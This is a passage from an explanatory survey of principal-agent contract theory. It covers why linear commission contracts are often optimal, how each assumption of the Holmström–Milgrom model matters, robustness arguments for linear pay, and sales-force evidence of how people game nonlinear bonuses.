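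Now suppose the manufacturer sees only total profit. The agent then earns the same rate on both accounts and puts equal effort into each, since that is the easiest way to produce a given average profit. The two accounts behave like a single account with a noise variance of 0.6 and a cost curvature of 0.5. The best slope is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625, and the surplus is 0.625. The manufacturer loses about 6 percent of the surplus because the single rate is too high for the noisy account and too low for the precise one.

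In this case pay is a constant share of profit, which the theorem for separate periods did not establish. The noise is the same however the agent divides her effort, so the principal cannot distinguish between two divisions with the same average profit. He can influence only the total, so the problem reduces to one with a single account.

The principal can also use an account that the agent does not affect. If orders in the neighbouring region have correlation ρ with the noise in the representative's own orders, the manufacturer can subtract a suitable multiple of the neighbouring orders from her results, which reduces the noise variance from σ² to σ²(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls from 0.5 to 0.18, the best slope in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.74, and the surplus rises in proportion.

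### From short periods to continuous time

People adjust their effort from day to day or week to week rather than at every instant, so the continuous model is useful mainly if it gives nearly the right answer when periods are short.

Hellwig and Schmidt proved that it does. They consider a sequence of models with more and more periods, in which the result of each period shrinks in proportion to the square root of its length, like the steps of σ/√m above. In the example with two possible steps, the agent's cost of changing the probabilities by a given amount is the same however short the period is, but the benefit shrinks with the size of the steps, so she chooses smaller and smaller changes. She can choose the whole distribution of results in each period, but in the limit she controls only the drift, because the changes worth making are too small to affect the variance of the total.

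As the periods become shorter, the best effort and the best payments approach those of the continuous model, and they are already close when the periods are quite long. In the example with two possible steps, the exact payments that make the representative choose an effort of 0.5 amount to a slope of 0.486 with monthly periods and 0.498 with 100 periods a year, compared with 0.5 in the limit.

This answers the question for contracts based on separate accounts. The result for total profit is harder to connect with short periods because, as the example with profits of −1, about 0.368 and 1 showed, the principal can work out from profit figures how often each event occurred. This is possible however short the periods are, but not in continuous time.

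Hellwig and Schmidt close the gap by also assuming that the principal sees only total profit at the end, and that the agent can secretly destroy some of it first. Pay then can't fall as reported profit rises, because the agent would destroy profit to reach a lower total that paid more. Asking her to report each period's results would not help the principal.

In the example, suppose the principal wants to discourage the middle result. Ten middle results add up to about 3.68, while six results of 1 and four of −1 add up to 2. The principal would like to pay less for 3.68 than for 2, but an agent with 3.68 could destroy 1.68 and report 2, so pay can't fall as the total rises. Without this restriction, the pay rule could swing up and down more and more widely as the periods became shorter.

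Under these assumptions, and with some technical limits on the agent's choices, Hellwig and Schmidt show that a contract linear in total profit is approximately optimal. For any small loss the principal will tolerate, the contract from the continuous model, plus a tiny extra payment to ensure the agent accepts, comes within that loss of the best possible contract if periods are short enough. They suspect that the agent's ability to destroy profit is not essential and that other limits on what the principal knows would have the same effect.

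Holmström and Milgrom had also suggested a simpler reason for paying the agent a share of profit, which is that her cost might depend only on the average profit she aims for, not on how she achieves it. Hellwig and Schmidt found that this reasoning fails with separate periods. If only the average affected her cost, the principal would want her to produce only the two profit levels closest to it, because this would reduce the risk in her pay. But the theorem requires every profit level to remain possible.

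## What each condition does, and what happens without it

Holmström and Milgrom's proof works because the principal faces the same problem in every period, whatever has happened before. Most of their conditions rule out some way the past could change that problem, for example by making the agent richer or bringing her close to a limit on her losses. When a condition fails, pay under the best contract usually has to depend on something besides total output, though in a few cases it stays linear anyway.

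### Preferences without wealth effects

A run of good results makes the agent richer. *Tractability in Incentive Contracting* (Edmans and Gabaix, 2009) distinguishes two ways this could change her behaviour. She might become more willing to bear risk. An extra dollar would also mean less to her, so the same commission would motivate her less if effort were as unpleasant as before.

CARA utility removes the first effect but not the second, which occurs with any risk-averse agent. Holmström and Milgrom therefore also measured the cost of effort in money. If a dollar matters less to the agent, the cost of her effort also matters less, and the two changes cancel out.

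Neither assumption describes people very well. Edmans and Gabaix point to ample evidence that people accept a given gamble more readily as they get richer, and working harder usually doesn't require spending money.

Suppose instead that the agent's utility from pay is its square root, and that doing a second task would lower her utility by one unit. The principal has promised her 3 units of utility after a bad result on the first task, which costs 9 in money, and 5 units after a good result, which costs 25. To compensate her for the second task, the principal must promise one more unit, which costs an extra 16 − 9 = 7 after the bad result and 36 − 25 = 11 after the good one.

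The principal may therefore want her to do the second task only if the first went badly. Her pay is then 16 or 25. If she did the second task only after a good result, her pay would be 9 or 36, which is riskier and costs more on average. Under the 1987 preferences, the second task would cost the principal the same either way.

Hemmer makes this point in an unfinished draft. Using the same square-root utility, he shows that the principal does better by letting later effort depend on earlier results, because a varying workload provides some of the incentive that would otherwise have to come from pay. The best contract then depends on the order of events.

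Hemmer also gives a condition under which running totals are enough again. The principal must choose a technology at the start that is productive only at one level of effort, so effort can't vary later. Square-root utility then has a useful property. If the agent's utility moves up or down by 1 from any level U, the average cost to the principal is

[(U + 1)² + (U − 1)²]/2 = U² + 1,

so the risk adds 1 to the cost however well off she is. In Hemmer's model, the agent's utility from pay is linear in her results, and pay itself is therefore a square. If her utility is 1 + 0.5X, she receives 1 for a result of 0, 2.25 for a result of 1 and 4 for a result of 2. Each further unit of output earns her more than the last, a little like a stock option.

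No other utility function keeps the cost of risk constant in this way, and Hemmer assumes the fixed level of effort instead of deriving it, so his convex contract is best seen as a special case.

### Pay and consumption only at the end

In the 1987 model, the agent receives and spends all her money after the last period. In *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Sannikov, 2007), the agent receives pay continuously and can't save or borrow. The relationship has no fixed end, and effort costs her utility instead of money.

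The principal now has to decide when to pay as well as how much. Sannikov shows that the principal needs to track only one number, the agent's promised value W, the total utility she can expect from then on. If he replaces the rest of the contract with terms worth the same to her, her earlier incentives don't change. He should therefore always continue with the most profitable terms that deliver W.

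Write δ for the rate at which both sides discount the future, s for the current rate of pay, u(s) for the utility it gives her, h(e) for her cost of effort and b for her stake, now measured in utility. The promised value then changes according to

dW = δ[W − u(s) + h(e)] dt + b(dX − e dt).

We can read this as a debt that the principal owes the agent. It grows with interest, falls as he pays her and rises to compensate her for effort. It also rises when output is better than expected and falls when output is worse, which motivates her.

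The contract is still approximately linear in new output over a short time, but not over a career, because pay, effort and the stake all depend on W. While W is low, the principal pays nothing, and the agent works for the prospect of later pay. As W rises, she earns more. Her effort can rise or fall, because a higher W makes effort more expensive to compensate but can also make it cheaper to expose her to risk.

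In Sannikov's basic model, the agent eventually retires permanently. W can't fall below zero, because pay can't be negative and she can always choose not to work. If W reaches zero, the only contract with that value to her pays nothing from then on, so she stops working. If W becomes high enough, she stops working and receives a constant income for life, because she is then so well off that paying her to work would cost more than her output is worth.

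Outside offers and promotions change how the relationship ends. An agent with a good enough outside offer quits instead of retiring at the bottom, and a principal who can train the agent for a bigger job may promote her instead of retiring her at the top. The principal delays the promotion because training is costly and makes the agent more attractive to other employers. Until then, the agent accepts lower wages because she expects to be promoted.

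Possamaï and Touzi (2020), in *Is there a Golden Parachute in Sannikov's principal–agent problem?*, found important gaps in Sannikov's proof and narrowed one of his conclusions. Sannikov claimed that paid retirement at the top occurs whenever the first bit of effort has a positive marginal cost. Possamaï and Touzi showed that it never occurs if this cost is too high, and that the shape of the utility function can also rule it out. Their proof confirmed another of Sannikov's results, that an agent with a poor outside option receives more than she needs to accept the job.

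Retirement results mainly from the agent's preferences rather than the timing of her pay. Sannikov notes that the upper retirement point may disappear under the 1987 preferences, and that the agent may never reach the lower retirement point if her utility has no lower limit.

Spreading a loss over time reduces the cost of risk. Suppose an unlucky result costs the representative $10,000. If she can spread the loss over ten years, she spends $1,000 less each year. The variance of her spending in each year is then a hundredth of what it would be if she took the whole loss in one year, so the total cost of the risk over the ten years is about a tenth as large. Sannikov credits Roy Radner, and Fudenberg, Holmström and Milgrom, with showing that the outcome approaches the first best as the agent becomes very patient. In the 1987 model, a longer job doesn't reduce the cost of risk this way, because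 the agent spends everything at the end.

### No floor under pay

In the numerical example for the continuous model, the representative ended the year owing the manufacturer money about 24 percent of the time. Most employees wouldn't agree to this, and many couldn't pay.

*A Continuous-Time Dynamic Contracting Problem with Limited Liability and Finite Horizon* (Bovo, De Angelis and Villeneuve, 2026) adds only limited liability, the condition that final pay can't be negative, to the continuous model. The agent still has CARA preferences, and the principal pays her once, on a fixed date.

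The floor applies only to the final payment, but it affects the contract from the first day. Let W again be the agent's certainty equivalent of her final pay minus the cost of her remaining effort. She could always stop working and collect at least zero, so W can never be negative. If W falls to zero, she must be certain to receive nothing, because any chance of a positive payment would make W positive. Her pay then no longer depends on her output, so she stops working, however much of the year is left.

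A bad start can therefore end useful work early. To make this less likely, the principal reduces the agent's stake when W is low, so that further bad luck does less damage. Bovo and colleagues find a simple expression for the best stake at any moment:

stake = b × (probability that W stays above zero until the end),

where b is the slope from the 1987 model. In the example with b = 0.5, suppose the representative has had a poor spring and there is a 60 percent chance that W will stay above zero. Her stake should be 0.3, and since c is 1, her effort is also 0.3. The probability itself depends on the stakes the principal will choose later, so he has to solve for both together.

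For a given W, the stake rises as the end approaches because there is less time for W to reach zero. On the last day, the stake is very close to b for any agent with W above zero. A higher W also raises the stake, but each further increase adds less because a high W is already unlikely to reach zero.

Total output is no longer enough to determine pay. Two representatives can finish the year with the same total, one after steady results and the other after a disastrous spring and a lucky autumn. If the second one's W reached zero in the spring, she receives nothing, because paying her for the recovery wouldn't reward any effort.

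The floor also changes what the principal offers at the start. If the agent's outside option is worth zero, the 1987 contract is also worth zero to the agent. With limited liability, a contract worth zero to her would produce no work, so the principal promises her more. Bovo and colleagues call this extra amount a "Golden Hello". It buffers her against bad luck, and its optimal size increases with the length of the contract.

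These are theoretical predictions, and data on pay alone would not easily confirm them, because economists already have another explanation for stronger incentives near the end of a career, known as career concerns. A young manager works hard partly to build a reputation, while one close to retirement has less reason to build one, so the employer has to offer her a stronger incentive. Limited liability produces the same pattern even when reputation plays no role.

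### Independent and similar periods

The 1987 model assumes that c and σ² stay the same over time and that luck in one period doesn't carry over to the next.

If only the first assumption fails, and both sides know in advance how conditions will change, the contract is easy to fix by calculating the best stake for each moment from that moment's values. Suppose r is 2 and c is 1, and the noise variance is 0.5 in summer and 1.5 in winter. The manufacturer's best commission is then 50 percent on summer orders and 25 percent on winter orders. Pay is still linear, but in two seasonal totals instead of one annual total.

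Memory looks like a harder problem. Sales might tend to return to a normal level after a good or bad month, or a success might help to bring about the next one. Abi Jaber and Villeneuve (2022), in *Gaussian Agency problems with memory and Linear Contracts*, allow for almost any such pattern, provided that the noise is normally distributed. Let K(T, t) be the weight that what happens at time t still has in output at the final date T. In their model, effort a and noise both pass through K:

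X_T = g + ∫ K(T, t)(a_t dt + dB_t),

where g is what output would be on average without effort. The 1987 model is the special case in which K always equals σ.

They found that the best contract is still linear in final output. If effort costs κa²/2 and the principal is indifferent to risk, the slope is

b = 1/(1 + rκ),

which doesn't depend on K. (It agrees with the earlier formula, since κ = cσ² when the same effort is measured in units of output.) The pattern of memory affects only the fixed part of pay and the timing of effort, which is bK(T, t)/κ at time t.

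The slope stays the same because memory scales the effects of effort and noise equally. If only a tenth of a lucky order in January still shows in the December total, only a tenth of the effect of January's effort does too, so January is as informative as any other month.

If output returns to normal at a rate of 2 per year, an effect from the start of the year shrinks to e⁻², or 13.5 percent, of its original size by the end. The agent's effort at the start is therefore 13.5 percent of her effort at the end. If output instead tends to move away from its starting point, she works hardest at the beginning, when a small push has the largest effect.

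The optimality of a single rate depends largely on the assumption that effort and noise share the same memory. In the seasonal example, winter added noise without making effort more productive, so the manufacturer needed two rates. If winter had made effort more productive in the same proportion as it increased the noise, a single rate would have been best.

Abi Jaber and Villeneuve also show that the principal gains nothing by observing output more often than he needs to calculate the final payment, even if he would otherwise see it only at occasional audits. With several tasks, pay linear in total output is still best if effort is equally costly on each task. If the costs differ, the principal generally loses something by basing pay only on the total.

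### An agent who can change the risk

In the continuous model, the agent can raise average output but can't change σ. Real agents can often change it, for instance by choosing between safe and risky customers.

Under linear pay, this choice creates a new conflict. Take r = 2 and b = 0.5, and suppose the representative could sell a new product that would raise the variance of output by 0.2 and its average by 0.08. Her share of the extra output would be 0.04, but the extra risk would cost her (r/2)b² × 0.2 = 0.05, so she would turn the product down. The product would be worth 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03 to her and the manufacturer together. She is too cautious because she bears all the cost of the risk but receives only half the gain.

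A principal who watches the path of output can correct this because he can measure the variance of output. In the earlier example with 10,000 periods a year, the squared movements in output add up to 0.5, which is σ², almost regardless of the agent's effort. The manufacturer could therefore pay her an extra 0.125 for each unit of measured variance. The new product would bring her another 0.025, and she would accept it.

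The general contracts of Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi can include a term of this kind, which makes pay depend on the measured variability of output as well as its level. But pay can still be linear in output. If the principal wants the same level of risk all year, the extra term is a fixed sum for an agent who takes that level of risk. Jaeyoung Sung proved in 1995 that, with CARA preferences and effort measured in money, the best contract remains linear when the agent also controls the variance.

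Limits on when the agent can act matter more. In a paper from 2000 that Edmans and Gabaix cite, Holger Müller lets output follow a Brownian motion but allows the agent to change her effort only at certain dates. Linear contracts are then no longer optimal, even if those dates are very close together. Between two dates, the agent makes one choice and the result is normally distributed. Mirrlees found that rare, severe penalties do better than linear contracts in that case. Hellwig and Schmidt avoid this problem because their agent chooses the probability of every possible result in each short period.

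### Commitment and the ratchet effect

The principal in the 1987 model signs one contract for the whole job and keeps to it, but he could do just as well with a series of short contracts.

In the ten-bid example, the manufacturer could offer a separate contract for each bid. He would want to offer the same terms each time, whatever had happened on earlier bids, and the representative would be just willing to accept them. The manufacturer has to keep his word only until the result of the current bid is known.

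Fudenberg, Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Short-Term Contracts and Long-Term Agency Relationships*, gave more general conditions under which short contracts do as well as a long one:

- The contracts can depend on everything that both sides observe.
- The agent can save and borrow on the same terms as the principal.
- Whenever they sign a new contract, both sides know the same things about the work and the agent's preferences.
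- Any efficient contract that is worse for the agent is better for the principal. (Otherwise a long contract might rely on a threat that hurts both, and they would drop it when the time came to carry it out.)

The third condition often fails. A manufacturer with a new sales region doesn't know how many pumps the region will buy, so he learns about demand from the first year's orders. If orders are high, he concludes that the region is easy and raises the target for the second year. The representative can foresee this, so she has a reason to hold back in the first year. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

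Suppose she receives 50 percent of her output above a target each year, and each extra unit of output in the first year raises the second year's target by 0.4. An extra unit in the first year then earns her 0.5 that year but lowers her second-year pay by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Her net gain is 0.3, so with c = 1 her first-year effort falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

The manufacturer could raise the first year's commission to 70 percent, which would bring her real stake back to 0.5. But she might then work very hard for a year, collect the high commission and leave before the higher target applied. He could also promise at the start not to use the first year's results to set the second year's target. Long-term commitment is valuable here, but the promise is hard to keep because he would gain by breaking it once he had seen the orders.

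The effect can also go the other way. High orders improve the representative's outside option if they are evidence of her own talent and rival firms can see them. The manufacturer then has to pay her more in the second year, so she has an extra reason to work hard in the first. This is the career concerns effect mentioned above.

### A different route to simple contracts

Edmans and Gabaix obtain simple contracts without CARA utility, normally distributed noise or a money cost of effort. They do this by changing the order of events so that the agent sees each period's noise before choosing her effort. For example, a manager might learn how strong demand is before deciding how hard to work.

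With a single period and a cost of effort C(e) in money, the argument takes only a few lines. If the noise is ε, the agent chooses e to maximise

s(ε + e) − C(e).

Her utility function doesn't matter, because by now she faces no risk. Suppose the principal wants the same effort e* whatever the noise turns out to be. The slope of the pay rule must then satisfy

s′(ε + e*) = C′(e*) for every ε.

The right side is a constant. As ε varies, output takes every value in its range, so the slope must be the same throughout that range, which makes pay linear. In a one-period model with the usual order of events, the incentive only has to be strong enough on average over the possible values of the noise, and contracts of many shapes can achieve this.

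With several periods, the agent still faces risk from later noise, but the principal can derive the same kind of contract by working backwards from the last period. Edmans and Gabaix show that the contract also keeps its form in continuous time, where effort and noise occur together.

If the burden of effort is measured in utility instead of money, the condition becomes u′(s)s′ = C′(e*), where u is the agent's utility from pay. Utility from pay is then linear in output, but pay itself rises more and more steeply, because a richer agent needs a larger reward for the same effort. With square-root utility, pay is again the square of a linear function of output, as in Hemmer's draft. In a third case, pay and effort enter the agent's preferences multiplicatively, and each unit of output changes pay by a given percentage. Edmans and Gabaix think this case suits chief executives. For example, a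 contract might raise an executive's pay by about 5 percent when the company's value rises by 10 percent.

So far the target effort e* has been given, and the contract is the cheapest way to obtain it. Finding the best target is usually harder. Edmans and Gabaix avoid this problem by considering agents whose work affects very large sums. If a chief executive can add 1 percent to the value of a $20 billion company, the gain is $200 million, far more than any plausible compensation for her effort and risk. The principal should therefore always ask for the maximum productive effort. In an extension, he first decides how high this maximum will be, for example by choosing the size of a plant, and at that stage risk and the cost of effort matter again.

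Hemmer objects that the result depends mostly on this assumption. If one action is best in every period regardless of what has happened, he argues, the 1987 proof extends to other preferences without changing the order of events. He also doubts that many managers see all the noise before they act, since firms would then have good reason to hire monitors who could see it too. Edmans and Gabaix acknowledge that the noise in their model can't be measurement error, because an agent doesn't normally know in advance how her employer will mismeasure her work.

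The table sets out the conditions of the 1987 model and what follows when each one fails.

| Condition | What it does in the proof | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| CARA preferences, with effort costs in money | Keeps past luck from changing the agent's response to risk and pay | The best effort depends on past results; pay is convex in one special case (Hemmer) |
| Pay and consumption only at the end | Leaves only total pay to decide | A promised value governs pay and effort, and may lead to retirement (Sannikov; Possamaï and Touzi) |
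| No floor under pay | Allows the same stake after any losses | The stake shrinks as the promised value nears zero (Bovo and colleagues) |
| Independent, similar periods | Makes the same stake best at every date | Known changes call for separate rates; pay stays linear if effort and normal noise share the same memory (Abi Jaber and Villeneuve) |
| The agent controls only the average | Keeps the amount of risk fixed | Pay may also depend on measured variance (Cvitanić and colleagues), but can remain linear in output (Sung) |
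| Commitment to the whole contract | Keeps results from changing later terms | Short contracts do as well if both sides always know the same things (Fudenberg and colleagues); otherwise the ratchet effect can weaken incentives |

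## Why complicated pay rules are gamed

Salespeople earn commissions in many trades that don't meet the 1987 conditions, so the theorem alone can't explain why linear pay is common. Holmström and Milgrom attributed their result partly to a more general idea, that an agent who acts many times has many ways to respond to a pay rule and can use them to exploit a complicated one.

### A bonus on two bids

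Suppose the representative bids for two orders, one after the other. As in the ten-bid example, preparing a bid properly costs her $2,000 and raises her chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8. Instead of a commission, the manufacturer promises her $20,000 if she wins both orders.

The bonus is large enough to make her prepare the first bid properly. If she loses that bid, the second can't affect her pay, so she makes no effort on it. She therefore prepares the second bid properly only if she wins the first, which happens with probability 0.8. If the bonus requires only one order, winning the first bid already secures it, so she prepares the second properly only if she loses the first, which happens with probability 0.2.

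Under a commission, the second order adds the same amount to her pay whatever happened to the first.

| Pay rule | Chance that she prepares the second bid properly | Orders won on average |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for winning both | 0.8 | 1.52 |
| Bonus for winning at least one | 0.2 | 1.28 |
| Sufficient commission on each order | 1 | 1.6 |

A real salesperson can also move orders between months. Holmström describes one with a monthly sales target. If she is far short of it near the end of the month, or has already met it, she may push sales into the next month to get a head start on the next bonus.

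The bonus can be the better contract despite the lost effort. Suppose the representative doesn't mind risk but can't pay the manufacturer anything. A commission must be at least $5,000 per order to make her work, which costs the manufacturer an average of $8,000 over the two bids. A bonus of $8,750 for winning both is enough to make her start, and she collects it with probability 0.64, at an average cost of $5,600. The bonus therefore saves the manufacturer $2,400 on average but loses it 0.08 orders, so it is better unless an order is worth more than $30,000.

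But this saving disappears if she has another way to reach the bonus. Suppose she can offer both orders to a single customer as a package, which the customer accepts or refuses as a whole. If she makes no effort, the customer accepts with probability 0.4. She wins 0.8 orders on average, the same as with two careless separate bids, but her chance of winning both rises from 0.16 to 0.4, so she can expect $3,500. Two properly prepared separate bids would leave her with $2,000 after her costs, and a properly prepared package, which costs $4,000 and succeeds with probability 0.8, would leave her with $3,000. So she offers the careless package, and the manufacturer gets about half as many orders as before.

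A representative on commission gains nothing from the package, because her average pay depends only on the average number of orders. To make her prepare the package properly, the manufacturer would have to raise the bonus to $10,000. It would pay the bonus 80 percent of the time, at an average cost of $8,000, the same as the commission.

### Agents who choose among gambles

The package is a gamble that makes extreme results more likely without changing the average. Diamond's 1995 working paper *Managerial Incentives*, published in 1998, considers an agent who, whether or not she works, can rearrange the chances of different results in any way that preserves average profit. If neither side minds risk and pay can't be negative, a linear contract costs no more than any other contract that makes her work. Other contracts, such as the $10,000 bonus, can cost the same.

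Few agents have access to every possible gamble, so Diamond's main argument assumes less. A manager makes an effort and then chooses freely among the strategies that the effort has opened up. Suppose her firm can earn nothing, $1 billion or $2 billion. By choosing safer projects, she can raise the chance of the middle result to g, but this reduces the chance of the best result to 0.5 − g². If she receives s₂ for the middle result and s₃ for the best one, she maximises

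s₂g + s₃(0.5 − g²),

and chooses g = s₂/(2s₃). Only the ratio of the two payments affects her choice.

Average profit, in billions of dollars, is 1 + g − 2g², which peaks at 1.125 when g = 0.25. She chooses g = 0.25 if her pay is proportional to profit, which means s₂ is half of s₃. If she is paid only for the best result, she chooses g = 0, and the firm makes $125 million less on average.

Paying only for the best result might still be the cheapest way to motivate effort, since that result may be the strongest evidence that the manager worked hard. But if a few million dollars is enough to motivate the manager, a better contract can't save the firm more than that. Diamond showed that as the cost of effort shrinks relative to profits, the optimal contract approaches a linear one.

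This holds only if the manager has enough choices. With four possible results, the principal sets two ratios between payments. If the manager can adjust only one thing, many contracts lead her to the same strategy, so the principal can pick the cheapest, which need not be linear.

Diamond's argument also limits the informativeness principle, which implies that a manager's pay should depend on how her firm's results compare with those of its industry. A manager who can alter how closely her firm follows the industry may sacrifice profit to look better in the comparison. Diamond found that when the cost of effort is small relative to profits, the best contract makes pay depend very little on other firms' results.

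### A principal who does not know the agent's options

Holmström and Milgrom wrote in 1987 that linear rules were probably popular because they are robust, but that their model didn't make this point as effectively as they would have liked. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies the problem directly. In its model, the principal knows some of the actions the agent can take and suspects there are others, but has no idea how likely they are. The principal therefore judges each contract by the lowest average profit it could produce, whatever else the agent can do. The model assumes that both sides are indifferent to risk and that pay can't be negative.

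A linear contract gives the principal a guarantee. Suppose it pays the agent a share α of output, and let V be what she would expect from her best known action, after subtracting its cost. She will take an unknown action only if it is worth at least V to her. Since no action has a negative cost, her average pay is then at least V too. The principal keeps (1 − α)/α dollars for every dollar he pays her, so his average profit is at least

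V × (1 − α)/α.

In Carroll's example, the agent receives a third of output and can expect 400 from a known action. The principal can therefore count on at least 800.

We still have to show that no other contract guarantees more. For any contract, we can plot pay against output and mark each action the agent might take as a point showing its average output and average pay. Because these are averages, each point must lie on the pay curve or in the region enclosed by straight lines between points on the curve. The agent accepts only points with average pay of at least V, where V is now her best known payoff under this contract. The worst case for the principal is the point in the region at height V with the lowest output.

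Now draw a straight line that touches the region at this point and has the whole region on or below it, and use the line as a new contract. It pays at least as much as the old contract for every output, so the agent still expects at least V. Along the line, higher average pay also comes with higher profit for the principal. His profit therefore can't fall below the old worst case. If the line pays the agent something for zero output, he can subtract that fixed sum from every payment without changing her choices, which leaves a linear contract. (Carroll treats separately a few special cases, such as a contract that pays nothing.)

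If the known action that the principal relies on costs c and produces y on average, the best share is √(c/y), and the guarantee is (√y − √c)².

### Whether the worst case is too cautious

Suppose the representative is bidding for a single order worth $40,000 and doesn't mind risk. A proper bid brings in $32,000 on average and costs her $2,000, so Carroll's share is √(2/32), or 25 percent, and the manufacturer's guarantee is $18,000.

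If the manufacturer knew that she could only bid carefully or carelessly, it would offer 12.5 percent, the smallest share that makes her careful, and keep $28,000 on average. At 25 percent it keeps $24,000 on average, but its guaranteed profit rises from $14,000 to $18,000. Whether the higher guarantee is worth giving up $4,000 on average depends on how likely she is to have other options, a probability that the worst-case criterion ignores.

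The worst case here is fairly mild because the agent still acts in her own interest. When she is paid 25 percent, the worst case is that she knows a way to win the order with probability 0.6 without effort. This would earn her $6,000, the same as a proper bid after its cost, and leave the manufacturer with $18,000.

The best contract is still a constant share of output, possibly with a fixed sum added, when the principal knows the lowest possible cost of producing any given average output. Carroll uses this version of the model to answer the objection that nobody can produce that much for nothing. The result also holds if the principal allows for only one unknown action, as long as that action could differ widely from the known ones.

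This approach fails if the agent might be able to steal all the output, because then no contract guarantees the principal anything. It also depends on a lower limit on the agent's pay, because without one the principal could sell the agent the job for a fixed fee.

Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, found that whenever the best single linear contract pays the agent a positive share, the principal can guarantee himself more by choosing at random between linear contracts with different shares. This helps only if he believes that randomising protects him against what he doesn't know.

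Carroll doubts that people who write contracts literally maximise their worst-case payoff. He thinks they more likely can't describe their problem precisely, so they settle for a rule that works reasonably well in many versions of it. He also warns economists not to use his theorem to justify assuming linear pay in models where the principal knows all the agent's options. The best share in such a model generally differs from the one in his theorem, as in the example, where the two shares are 12.5 and 25 percent.

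He also disagrees with Holmström and Milgrom about why the contract in their theorem is linear. He thinks it is linear because the best incentives at each moment don't depend on past results, not because the agent has many ways to respond. The two-bid example partly supports him. Because the representative can reconsider, the bonus produces less effort on the second bid, but this loss is not enough to make a commission the better contract.

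### Agents who can add risk

*Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a pessimistic principal. In its model, the agent makes an effort, sees how things are going and can then gamble freely, as long as the gamble doesn't change the average result. A chief executive who is about to miss an earnings target might cut maintenance, for example, which improves this year's figures at the risk of a serious failure later.

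Suppose the representative gets $10,000 if her sales reach $100,000, but she expects to sell only $80,000. She takes a gamble with an 80 percent chance of reaching $100,000 and a 20 percent chance of selling nothing. Her average sales are still $80,000, but her average pay rises from nothing to $8,000. Since she can do this from any starting point below the target, the bonus works like a commission of 10 percent on sales up to $100,000 and nothing on sales beyond that. If the manufacturer offered her that commission directly, her average pay and her incentive to work would be the same, and she would have no reason to gamble.

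The same reasoning applies wherever pay makes the agent's utility rise more and more steeply. She gambles there, so the principal can do at least as well with a contract under which her utility rises at a constant or decreasing rate. Barron and colleagues call this the no-gaming constraint, and its effect depends on the agent's attitude to risk:

- If she doesn't mind risk and pay has a floor, the principal would like to concentrate pay on the very best results, which are the strongest evidence of effort. The constraint prevents this at every level of output, so a linear contract is best.
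- If she dislikes risk, the best contract may make her utility linear in output at low levels and flatten out at higher ones.

If gambling is costly for an agent who doesn't mind risk, the principal can use a contract that pays slightly more for each additional unit of output than for the last without tempting her to gamble. As the cost of gambling falls to zero, this contract approaches a linear one.

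Carroll's principal must also guard against actions that reduce risk, which would let the agent exploit a contract whose pay flattens out. In Barron and colleagues' model, the agent can only add risk, so such contracts are safe. They also show that choosing when a sale counts is mathematically equivalent to choosing a gamble, so if pay steepens, the agent bunches her sales together for the same reason she would gamble.

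### What the arguments have in common

In *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, Walton and Carroll (2022) looked for the conditions under which the worst-case argument holds. They replaced the agent with a counterparty that might be a whole organisation. Under the first condition, Richness, if the counterparty might respond to a contract with a certain distribution of results, it might also respond with any other distribution that has the same average output and earns the counterparty more.

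The second condition, Responsiveness, is that if a new contract raises average pay for everything the counterparty might have chosen and lowers it for an option it would have rejected, the counterparty still rejects that option. Walton and Carroll proved that a linear contract gives the best guarantee when both conditions hold. They also proved that if Responsiveness fails in a way that matters, linear contracts are not best for some of the values the principal could place on the results.

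Linear pay is not always best, even when the representative has many options. Suppose the manufacturer hires a sales agency, whose manager then sets the representative's pay. Linear pay for the agency is still best if the manager knows everything the representative can do, or if she may know more than the manufacturer but plans for the worst about what she doesn't know. If she knows no more than the manufacturer and plans for the worst, Responsiveness fails, and a nonlinear contract can do better.

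### Evidence from sales forces

Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts*, studied American firms between 1985 and 1992. Salespeople and executives commonly have yearly targets, so he looked for changes in sales over each firm's fiscal year. Firms end their fiscal years in different months, which let him separate these changes from ordinary seasonal demand. Manufacturers sold more at the end of the fiscal year than in the middle, and less at the beginning. Prices in many industries also fell towards the end of the fiscal year, but the cuts couldn't explain the whole pattern.

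Such a pattern could mean that salespeople moved orders from one year to another, which gains the firm nothing, or that they worked harder as the deadline approached. In 2008, Steenburgh used records of individual salespeople at a large office equipment seller to try to distinguish the two. He found that lump-sum bonuses mainly made people work harder. Nonlinear pay seems to have worked as intended there, much as the bonus for two orders does when the representative can't offer a package.

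Gaming was expensive for a large software vendor that paid an accelerating commission, whose rate rose as a salesperson sold more. Suppose the rate is 5 percent on her first $500,000 of sales in a quarter and 15 percent after that. Two $500,000 deals earn her $50,000 if they close in different quarters and $100,000 if they close in the same one. If she gives one customer a 10 percent discount to change the date, she still earns $92,500. The vendor loses $50,000 in revenue and pays $42,500 more in commission than if the deals had closed in different quarters.

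Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that the vendor's salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. The mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of its revenue, though the scheme's net cost may have been lower, since the high rates may also have led people to sell more. Pricing may explain the contrast with the office equipment company, because a salesperson who can offer discounts can easily change when a customer buys.

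Managers can game targets too. In *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, Benson (2013) used pay records from 244 firms to study sales managers who had their own quotas. A manager close to her quota has a personal reason to keep poor performers and lower their quotas. Benson estimated that this motive explained 13 to 15 percent of the decisions to keep poor performers or adjust their quotas.

Firms sometimes respond by setting targets more often, so that a bad start matters less. *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* compared daily with monthly quotas in a field experiment. Daily quotas helped mainly the weaker salespeople, who no longer gave up towards the end of the month. Stronger salespeople, however, gave up more often early in the month. Salespeople also sold more cheap items and fewer high-margin products. Customers returned the cheap items less often, but the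 firm's profits fell.

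## Work with several parts, some badly measured

A linear commission gives the representative no reason to bunch her orders or gamble on them, but it still rewards only orders. Suppose the manufacturer also wants her to teach customers to maintain their pumps, because customers who know how are more likely to buy again years later. If nobody can measure the teaching, she earns nothing extra for it, and it takes time she could spend winning orders.

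Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, took the linear contract from their 1987 model and let the agent divide her effort among several tasks. They thought the model best suited to setting pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in work where profits build up from steady effort.

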